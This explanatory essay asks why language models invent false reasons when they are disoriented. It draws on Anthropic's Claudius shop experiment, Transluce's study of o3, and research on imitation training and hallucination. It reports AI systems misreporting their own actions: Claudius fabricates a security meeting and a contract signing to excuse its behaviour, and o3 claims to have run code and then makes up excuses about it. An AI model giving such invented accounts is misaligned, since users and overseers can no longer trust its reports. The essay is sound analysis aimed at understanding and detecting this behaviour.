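# Why language models invent reasons instead of admitting that they are lost

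## What is a confabulated reason, and how does it differ from a lie or a wrong guess?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting it piece by piece, a skill they learn mostly from things people wrote. A model is lost, or disoriented, when it has, for example, the wrong date, a mistaken idea of what it is, or no record of what it did a minute ago. Instead of saying so, as a lost person often would, it often gives an explanation that fits the conversation but is false. Such an explanation is called a confabulation. It fills a gap in knowledge, memory or self-knowledge, and nothing suggests an intent to deceive. The word comes from neurology, where it describes patients who produce false memories in good faith, and *Confabulation* (2024) prefers it to the looser "hallucination". Researchers disagree about why models confabulate.

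### The Claudius episode

In the spring of 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Staff from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, restocked it. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, it found suppliers competently but lost money overall. On the afternoon of 31 March it also began to behave strangely.

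Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find someone else to do the restocking. Lewis-Kraus adds in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article about Anthropic, that Claudius also said it had phoned the firm's main office to complain. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answered that the call seemed to be a hallucination and that the firm had no main office. Claudius replied that it had signed the original contract there in person, and gave the address as 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons.

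The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a Slack message in which Claudius claimed to be at the vending machine. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius, which Anthropic describes as alarmed by the confusion about its identity, then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

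By then it was April Fools' Day, and Claudius used the date to explain its behavior. It soon wrote in its private notes that it had met with Anthropic security and been told that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a real person. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave the baffled staff the same explanation and went back to selling snacks.

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledges that its set-up was somewhat deceptive. The instructions told Claudius that it was using email when its messages were going through Slack, and Andon Labs was secretly playing the part of the wholesalers. The model may also have taken the date, 1 April, as a cue to act silly. Sarah appeared the afternoon before, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because many servers use universal time, and 1 April in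 universal time began at five in the afternoon in San Francisco.

### Four different things to say when lost

Earlier in the experiment, Claudius had told customers to send their payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. This was a wrong guess, which the model supplied because the conversation needed an account name. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a more forgivable example, in which a model names France as the reigning football World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. Both are factual errors that anyone can correct by looking up the fact.

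*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a false answer as a lie only when the speaker knows the true one. Safety researchers mostly worry about strategic deception, a more specific behavior that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to a language model. It defines deception as a misrepresentation that affects what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The April Fools' story comes close to meeting that definition, since it got Claudius out of an awkward situation. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* called it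 lying to employees.

The security meeting is better described as a confabulated reason because, unlike the Venmo account, it served as an explanation. Staff wanted to know why a program had been claiming to own a blazer, and Claudius gave them a story with the right date, a familiar custom and a department it had just been writing to. The visit to Evergreen Terrace was a smaller example, used to support a claim about a phone call that Backlund had just refuted. A false reason like this can do more harm than a false account name, because a person who believes it stops looking for the real cause.

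Claudius could have admitted that it was disoriented. It could have said, for example, that there was no record of anyone called Sarah, that it could not tell why it had written that it was wearing a tie, and that somebody should check its notes. Its emails to security were the closest it came to such an admission, but they were not very close. According to Engadget, they told the guards to look for someone in a navy blazer and a red tie.

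The term "confabulation" has no settled definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist no matter what one changes when asking, for instance because the training data never contained the fact. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the same model can answer an equivalent question correctly. Claudius's claim to be a person would probably count as a semantic illusion, since it ran the shop for weeks without making that claim. This definition of confabulation is too narrow for the problem of invented reasons, because it excludes the more puzzling case, in which a model has the truth available somewhere and still produces a story.

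### What evidence would tell them apart

The wording of a message rarely shows whether it is a confabulated reason, a lie or a wrong guess, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the transcript. Under the labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), graders must not count mistakes or confusion as deception, or treat a contradiction as sufficient evidence of it.

One easy way to test whether a model is making something up is to generate its answer again. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then asks it to reveal the object. If that last reply is regenerated from the same point, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never picked one at the start. Similarly, a model that is making things up should give widely varying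 answers across repeated samples, while one with a false fact stored in it should keep giving the same answer. Applying the test to Claudius would mean going back to the moment before it invented the meeting and running it a hundred times from there. If it gave a software update as its explanation in one run and a colleague's prank in the next, it was inventing on the spot. Anthropic does not report running such a test.

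Resampling can miss a lie, though, because a liar who improvises will also tell a different story each time. To catch deception, Shanahan and colleagues suggest changing the listener. In their example, a dishonest car dealer faces one buyer who knows the mileage but not the car's age, and another who knows the age but not the mileage. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, and someone who plays both buyers will notice. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, habit is a better explanation than cunning.

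It is hard to establish what a model "knows". Asked on an ordinary day whether it can wear a tie, Claude would presumably say no, but that doesn't show that Claudius knew it couldn't. Smith and colleagues conclude that some prompts change what a model believes about itself, at least for the length of a conversation. They gave Google's Gemini an instruction stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Neither did the elaborate fictional roles in a popular honesty test, which Gemini almost always dropped when told that it could stop role-playing. Claudius looks more like the Qwen case, because it did not correct itself when employees pointed out that it had no body. The comparison is loose, since there is no record of anyone telling Claudius to stop role-playing.

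A model's private writing can help distinguish a lie from a confabulation. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the answer, and Smith and colleagues accept an explicit statement of deceptive intent there as good evidence of a lie. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence against one, because the chain of thought does not always reflect what produced the answer. Claudius's private writing was its notes, which mentioned the fictitious meeting before the staff heard about it. This suggests confabulation, since a liar has little reason to write false notes to itself. But the notes were also Claudius's memory, and a liar who wanted to keep a story straight would write it down too. Confabulation is still the better explanation, but it is not proven.

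### How a chat model comes to talk like someone

The competing explanations all refer to how companies build language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given tokens w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

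The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers feed the model a vast body of mostly human text and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that accurately predicting the worked solution to a multiplication problem requires knowing how to multiply, and that continuing a story about two rival colleagues requires some model of what each of them wants. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents of any kind and has no particular tendency to help anyone.

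Supervised fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses the same method on different text. People or other models write example replies, and the model learns to reproduce them. Together, the two stages make up imitation training, in which the model learns to match a given text word by word. The training material varies. Anthropic has trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises people on ethical dilemmas. It has also used machine-written documents that more closely resemble ordinary pretraining text and discuss Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

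In reinforcement learning, by contrast, no one supplies the right words. The model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the scorer rewards and what it fails to detect.

When a model is in use, its only record of a conversation is its context window, the stretch of text that it can process at one time. The window includes what the model wrote, but no separate record of why it wrote it. The shop's history was too long to fit, so Anthropic gave Claudius tools for taking notes. Once a false sentence is in the window or the notes, the model uses it to predict what comes next, just as it would use a true one. That may be how Claudius went from inventing a colleague to inventing a contract signing and then clothes for itself, although nobody has traced these steps inside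 the model.

The assistant persona is the character, with its manner and claimed traits, whose replies a chat model learns to produce. Marks and colleagues argue that a base model can already simulate countless characters, and that later training selects one and refines it. Because so many characters in the training text are human, the assistant sometimes talks as if it were human too. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues regard the blue blazer as an extreme case of this.

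### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis examined here is that models invent reasons because imitation training teaches them to continue a text as a confident, well-informed writer would, even when they lack that writer's knowledge.

This explanation accounts well for the content of what Claudius wrote. A human shopkeeper would deliver in person, would dress for work, and might well blame a prank if caught saying something absurd on 1 April. It explains the timing much less well, since the same training was in place on all the days when nothing odd happened. Shanahan and colleagues also wrote about base models, and said it was unclear how further training would affect their picture. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how assistants behave now, but less confidence that they are the whole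 explanation or will remain a good one as further training increases.

A competing explanation is that models invent reasons because they are rewarded for guessing. If scorers give credit for a good answer and none for "I don't know", a model that always answers will score higher, whatever it first imitated. The Claudius case is only weak evidence for this. Anthropic speculates that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, but the company was discussing discounts, and granting those to please customers is different from inventing meetings.

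Another rival explanation is that the model had no access to the facts and nothing to put in their place. In *Vending-Bench*, the simulated forerunner of the shop, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models an imaginary vending machine to run, with only the last 30,000 tokens of history in view and tools for taking notes. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its orders had arrived before they had, could not stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Yet the same model was capable of the job, averaging $2,218 in final net worth over five runs, against $844 for the one human who tried. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up, which suggested to them that memory limits were not the cause. But on Latent Space's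 *Reality*, a 2026 podcast episode, Backlund recalled that very full windows had more or less crashed the early models. The published finding deserves more weight than his recollection, though five runs per model is a small sample.

In the real shop, the missing-information explanation has a more direct problem, because Claudius's instructions included the words "You are a digital agent". If those instructions stayed in view, as they normally do, Claudius had the fact that should have ruled out its claim about wearing a blazer. The report on phase two of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a better-run shop, but by then the company had changed the model, the tools and the instructions, so the improvement doesn't show which change mattered.

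A fact that is present but unused suggests the last rival explanation, failed self-monitoring. On this view, the model has the information it needs, but no process reliably checks its next sentence against that information or detects that something has gone wrong. That would explain why nothing stopped the claim about the tie, but it is less useful for explaining the quality of the excuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes "meltdowns" in which long-running agents slide into loops, self-contradiction and made-up tool results, which is roughly what one might expect when checking fails and nothing else takes over. Claudius, however, stayed fluent and produced a story with a date, a motive and a department. Poor monitoring could let such a story through, but it would not explain where the story came from. The obvious source is training on human text.

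## Does imitating people who know their facts teach a model to fill gaps?

People usually know more than they write down. A local historian who writes that a church dates from 1742 has been to the archive, and someone explaining online why she missed a meeting remembers what happened that morning. A model in imitation training is trained on their sentences but has no access to the archive records or the memory. According to the imitation argument, it learns to write as these people do and invents details in place of the knowledge it lacks.

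Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, gave an early version of this argument. Let x be the text that the model can see, such as a question, and let z be whatever the writer knew and the model cannot see. A perfect imitator gives each reply this probability:

p(reply | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(reply | x, z)

The sum runs over every possible value of z, which is what the writer might have known. Each term multiplies the probability of z given the question by the probability that a writer who knew z would give that reply. Gao points out that drawing a reply from this distribution is equivalent to guessing z and then answering as someone who had really observed it would. The model need not take those two steps, but its replies are distributed as if it had.

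The formula treats "I don't know" like any other reply, so an imitator says it as often as writers do in that context, whatever the imitator knows. Gao worried most that the model would give no warning when information was missing, but would "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". Conversely, a model that knows more than the writer will copy the writer's ignorance and ask for information it doesn't need. The problem can also arise without hidden facts. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will still use a calculator only as often as they did.

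### A thousand birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 questions about people's birthdays. Writers answered 980 of them with a date and 20 with "I don't know", and nothing in the questions distinguishes those 20. The model then gets 1,000 new questions, 600 about people whose birthdays it has learned and 400 about people whose birthdays it has never seen. An honest respondent would say "I don't know" to those 400. A model that imitates the writers says it about 20 times, and because its refusals don't depend on what it knows, about 12 of them are for birthdays it has learned. It gives a date for about 392 of the 400 birthdays it has never seen, and about one of those dates is right by luck.

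The invented dates look just like the correct ones. Writers who know a birthday write "14 March", so a model that imitates them also writes an exact date, never "some time in spring, I think". Its uncertainty shows only if someone asks again and gets a different date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

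Training reinforces this behaviour. Pretraining scores a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, so a lower score is better. For one of the 400 strangers, if all 365 dates are treated as equally likely, the imitator gives 2% to "I don't know" and spreads 98% over the dates, for an average score of about 5.9. A candid model that gives 90% to "I don't know" scores about 8.0. Training therefore pushes the candid model towards the imitator, because "I don't know" is a bad prediction of what a knowledgeable person wrote, even though it may be true of the model.

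Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares models to pupils who guess on a test. Alexander argues that prediction training rewards lucky guesses and never punishes unlucky ones, so the interesting question is why models ever hold back. The claim about punishment is slightly off, because any probability a model gives to a wrong date is taken from the right one, which lowers the model's score. But Alexander is right that holding back is the behaviour that needs explaining. If the imitation argument is correct, it would be surprising for a base model to admit ignorance at the right moments.

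The figure of 2% could easily be too high, because people who don't know the answer seldom write. When someone asks a forum with 10,000 readers how to fix a boiler, the thousands who have no idea stay silent and the two who have repaired one reply. The model learns only from the replies, and almost everyone who replies knows something about the question. Encyclopedias contain even less writing by people who don't know their subject.

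### How much doubt there is in human text

One objection is that a model imitating human writing should be able to admit that it is lost, because human writing is full of doubt and confusion. Novels have lost and forgetful characters, scientists hedge, and much of the internet consists of people asking what is going on.

A model that imitates text should also learn to express doubt, but the imitation argument implies that the amount will depend on the genre and the scene instead of the model's own knowledge. Measuring how often training text expresses uncertainty is therefore useful, though the counts so far are rough. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted expressions of confidence and doubt in several kinds of text and found large differences between them. Among percentages, "100" is especially common in newspaper articles, which quote people who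 say they are absolutely certain, while "50" is more typical of books and Reddit comments. The researchers also sampled 10,000 examples from each of four datasets for fine-tuning chat models. In all of them except Tülu 3, words that strengthen a claim outnumbered words that weaken it, but most of the markers were neutral or ambiguous in all but one of the datasets. A count of words like "maybe" also doesn't give the share of questions that writers declined to answer, so the 2% in the birthday example remains an assumption.

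Ulmer and colleagues also put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models while varying the roles of speaker and listener. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed their confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, though the questions were no harder. The models had apparently learned that subjects speak humbly to monarchs. These were finished products, so later training may have contributed. It may also have contributed to ChatGPT's results in a *Columbia Journalism Review* test that Ulmer and colleagues cite, in which it misidentified news articles 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

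Base models allow a cleaner test. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter base model only on Classical Chinese. They then measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text a lower probability, on three sets of 92 historical statements. The average was 31 for real events, 75 for invented events, and 133 for statements that added an invention to a real event, such as one in which Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying. So the model had stored something about what did and did not happen.

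The Chinese model's wording reflected very little of this. It used phrases of ignorance in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones, where they should have been more common. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a polite convention in the old texts, where officials say "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail, which the model had learned to imitate. In similar tests on older English and Japanese models, the English ones, trained on web pages, hedged about 4% of the time whether or not the question was answerable. The Japanese ones, whose training text included Wikipedia, hardly ever hedged. While the Chinese model got better at telling real events from invented ones during training, its rate of hedging varied between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend.

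This is very close to what the formula predicts, but the experiment has weaknesses. The largest model had 1.56 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The English comparison rests on 30 questions and the Japanese one on ten. Chen and colleagues call the Chinese reversal only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. Invention is also a reasonable way to continue some of the prompts. The largest English model continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with 6.6 billion people, but a text that begins like that is more likely to be science fiction than a factual report. It is therefore plausible that language modelling alone never teaches a small model to express ignorance, but the claim is untested for large models.

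Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace models' confidence to particular training documents. They asked open models trivia questions and had them give a number for how likely their answers were to be right. For each question they retrieved ten training documents about its subject and ten that merely resembled the request for a confidence score. They then estimated which documents had more influence on the number by comparing how training on each document and on each answer would change the model. In OLMo2-13B, the documents about the subject had more influence in 0.78 comparisons for every one in which they had less. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, that ratio was 1.42. The larger model thus seems to have learned mostly how people sound when they state their confidence, while the smaller one drew more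 on material about the question's subject. Xia and colleagues warn that individual estimates of this kind are noisy, and opposite results from two related models don't support a general rule.

### What the pretraining theorem proves

The formula describes a perfect imitator, and no real model is one. Kalai and colleagues prove a result that covers any base model, however good or bad. They divide plausible replies into valid ones and errors, then set up a second task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees an equal mix of valid replies and random errors and has to sort them. A language model can serve as the classifier if one counts a reply as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, namely one divided by the smallest number of wrong replies that any question has. The theorem links the two tasks:

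err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − max|V| / min|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's replies that are errors, and err_IIV is the share of cases the classifier gets wrong. The fraction is the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays it is 2/364, since the valid replies are the true date and "I don't know". If the classifier can only guess at random about some facts, it is wrong half the time. Twice one half is one, so nearly everything the model generates about those facts will be false.

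The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces replies above the threshold with how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of those replies up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would make that change. A model could escape the bound by saying "I don't know" far more often than its sources do, but then it would no longer imitate them faithfully, and δ would be large.

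The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to make the problem worse. The bound is uninformative when wrong replies don't greatly outnumber valid ones, as in true-or-false questions. They handle those cases with a separate result.

For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, they derive a more concrete bound. A fact is a singleton if the training text states it exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the model can only guess birthdays it hasn't seen, and the share of singletons is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be one that never appeared. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to see more new ones tomorrow.

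The "about" leaves out a correction that depends on N, the number of training examples. The bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, along with δ and the small term 2/364. With 20% singletons, the guaranteed error rate before subtracting δ is just under 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million. The result is therefore mainly about very large bodies of text, the kind companies use.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier theorem that included neither questions nor the option of saying "I don't know". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations, where hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model's calibration worse and, in some cases,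 halved its hallucinations, as one would expect if a calibrated model has to guess.

Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human text very badly. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), therefore attributes hallucination partly to how developers grade finished models, which is a claim about later training.

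Models also give false answers when they aren't missing a fact. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, though the prompt contained the word. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. Kalai and colleagues class this error as the fault of a poor model, and the theorem covers such cases. But the theorem is only about the number of errors, and doesn't explain why an error should lead to an elaborate account that supports it.

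### How a guess becomes a story

The imitation formula suggests why the details of an invented story, such as Claudius's phone call and contract signing, are consistent with each other. A reply drawn from the formula reads like the work of one informed writer, so its details fit what that writer would have known. The formula doesn't explain how a model that writes one token at a time sticks to one guess.

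*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to explain how imitating an expert can teach a model to fill gaps. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model that watches learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model plays without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with complete certainty that the prize is there, when the correct probability is one half, because the chosen box held the prize in every game it has seen.

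The mistake is to treat one's own action as evidence of what an expert knew. Ortega and colleagues write the correct calculation with the "do" notation of causal inference, which marks an action as something the model did and not something it observed:

p(z | a) = 1 if z matches the choice a, but p(z | do(a)) = p(z) = 1/2

They also simulated a player at five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25%. In one run, a model that treated its own choices as evidence pulled the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. It also settled on a bad machine in a second run, but found the good one in a third. A model that treated its choices only as actions tried various machines first in all three of its runs and was mostly playing the best one by the end.

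The same thing can happen in a conversation. In ordinary text, someone who writes about a meeting with Sarah has usually met her, so the model continues as somebody who knows her, even if the model wrote that sentence itself.

Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible where the rest of the context makes the hidden facts plain, and large where it is ambiguous or uninformative. This is a good reason to expect more confabulation from a disoriented model, which has little besides its own words to rely on. The Claudius case is harder to explain this way, because the plain wording of the instructions should have weakened the delusion.

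Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed something like this in actual chat models. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions that the models could not be expected to solve in a single step. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether a senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, or whether a chain of flights connected two cities. Both models still began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer.

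GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, giving as its reason that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.) When Zhang and colleagues asked in a separate conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 answered no. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. A mathematician who answers "no" to a question like this has usually found a factor first. GPT-4 answered "no" before producing a factor, then gave a false one to support its answer.

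The percentages need some care because every number in the prime-number test was prime. The right answer to each follow-up question was therefore "no", and a model with a habit of saying "no" would seem to recognise its mistakes. The result still matters for the problem of invented reasons because it separates confabulation from ignorance. In many of these cases, the model gave a false reason even though it could produce the relevant fact a moment later. Missing information can't explain these false reasons, but a model can produce them by imitating human explanations, which nearly always support the answer they follow.

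Zhang and colleagues reduced errors by asking the models to think step by step before answering. The error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. The models are old, and reasoning before answering has since become common practice, so the error rates are now mostly of historical interest.

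Snowballing also appears in newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examines long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In the largest, it was 2.85 times as likely. Part of this is because some topics are harder than others. Answers that contained both kinds of claim suggest that the model knew something about the topic, and among these the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71.

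That control is sensible but incomplete, because a model may know a person's career well and their childhood not at all, and the childhood errors will then appear together. The ratio's increase with model size could also come from larger models making fewer errors after a true claim, without making more after a false one. Still, errors in a long answer do come in runs, as they should if the model treats its own earlier sentences as written by someone who knew the facts.

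### Fine-tuning on facts that the model lacks

In supervised fine-tuning, as in pretraining, a model imitates people who know more than it does. The example replies may contain facts it has never come across. Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg suspected that this teaches a model to make things up. For example, if a model is trained to name the county a village is in when it doesn't know where the village is, it may learn to guess.

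Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, taking the most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

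The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. With 50 passes it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions dropped. A simple linear equation fits the in-between stages well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 · (share that is unknown and learned)

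The worst case was a dataset of only unknown facts. With early stopping, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, but after 50 passes over the data it correctly answered only 55.8%. It also got worse at kinds of questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder.

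Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned a habit of answering without grounds. But the model did worse on questions it used to get right, so it could equally have forgotten the answers, since learning new facts may have overwritten old ones. Because the model always had to answer, the experiment cannot distinguish a new willingness to bluff from a loss of knowledge. It also used only one model and only short answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work with a third possibility, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This would produce false statements without any general habit of bluffing.

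Gekhman and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, its reply resembles the replies in its fine-tuning data to questions whose answers it didn't know. If those replies were confident, the model will answer confidently when it doesn't know. On this evidence, fine-tuning may have more influence than pretraining over how a chat model behaves when it is lost, although pretraining explains why it guesses in the first place.

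Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The model trained on this dataset declined about 41% of the test questions and answered 61.8% of the rest correctly. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. Longer training reduced accuracy with the original answers, but not with the replacements.

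This is a problem for the simplest version of the imitation argument, in which copying text word by word is enough to make a model bluff. Supervised fine-tuning also copies text word by word, but in this dataset "I don't know" marked gaps in the model's own knowledge, and the model learned to use the phrase accordingly. In ordinary text the phrase reflects a gap in the writer's knowledge, which the model can't see. The more cautious model made fewer errors, but it also withheld some answers that it would have got right. It answered about 36% of all the test questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while the model that attempted every question answered 43% correctly and 57% wrongly.

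## Why do models invent accounts of what they did a moment ago?

A model can lack information about its own recent actions, just as it can about a stranger's birthday. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published a study of this problem, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before each reply. The version Transluce tested had no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run some and defended the claim when testers questioned it.

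In one exchange, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number that was not prime and said it had generated and checked it with a Python program. When the user objected, o3 blamed a typing slip, which implied that someone had copied the number by hand, and later a clipboard glitch. When the user asked for the real prime, o3 said the number was lost because it had closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

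All of these things happen to programmers. The excuses also protect the original claim, because a number has to exist before someone can mistype it. The last excuse is especially hard to challenge because it leaves the user with nothing to check.

Human testers found the first examples, and Transluce then automated the search by having other language models, called investigators, chat with o3 and try to draw out false claims about its actions. In 400 "zero-shot" conversations per model, the investigator had only a description of the behaviour to look for. In 500 to 2,000 "few-shot" ones, it also had example conversations that showed the behaviour. Transluce compared o3 with four other OpenAI models: o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Other models also showed the behaviour, and the reasoning models did so more often than the two GPT models. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on an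 external laptop.

Transluce warns against reading its rates as general scores for truthfulness. The rates show that the prime-number exchange was not an isolated case, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would meet this failure, because the investigators were steering conversations towards it.

### What the model can still see

One of Transluce's explanations is that o3 couldn't see its earlier reasoning. Whenever a user sent a new message, OpenAI's software removed the model's previous chains of thought and kept only the visible conversation. So o3 could read its own statement that the prime had passed a test, but not the reasoning behind it, and anything it then wrote about its method was a reconstruction.

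A model asked what it did a moment ago has no record of it beyond the text of the chat. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, examine the places where a chat system could store a private thought. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same for all users and do not change during a chat. The chips that run the model cache intermediate results, but these follow entirely from the text and the weights, so a decision that the model never writes down leaves no trace there.

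A forum user demonstrated the effect by playing twenty questions with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. o4-mini said it had a mystery word in mind, but ChatGPT's summaries of its reasoning show it repeatedly searching for one. At the first question it considered an elephant, a piano, a volcano and a guitar. At the third it provisionally chose a paperclip. The player then asked whether the object was bigger than a breadbox, and o4-mini answered yes, although a paperclip is smaller. It kept giving answers that fitted the earlier ones, and at question 17 it congratulated the player on guessing the Statue of Liberty.

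The player then went back to the eighth question and, instead of asking whether the object was in North America, asked whether it was physically impressive when it was built. o4-mini said yes, with both the Statue of Liberty and the Golden Gate Bridge under consideration. The player next asked whether you would sail under the object on the way to a major American city. A host who had been thinking of the statue all along would have said no, but o4-mini said yes. One question later, it confirmed that the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge.

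This is the test that Shanahan and colleagues proposed, carried out on a real product. It is only one pair of games, and the sailing question was a strong hint. Missing reasoning also doesn't explain everything in these games. In the first game, when the player asked whether the object was a building, the reasoning summary proposed the Empire State Building and the answer "yes", but o4-mini replied "no". The software had not yet removed that reasoning, because it came from the same turn. But a separate model writes the summaries and may have garbled this one.

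The same user gave o4-mini a puzzle in which 20 villagers stand in a circle and every seventh one drops out. It correctly named villager 3 as the last one left. When the user asked how it got the answer, o4-mini said it had applied a standard formula in its head. That could be true, but o4-mini had no record to consult. DeepSeek-R1 had written its working into the visible reply, so it could quote round 17 word for word when the user asked for it.

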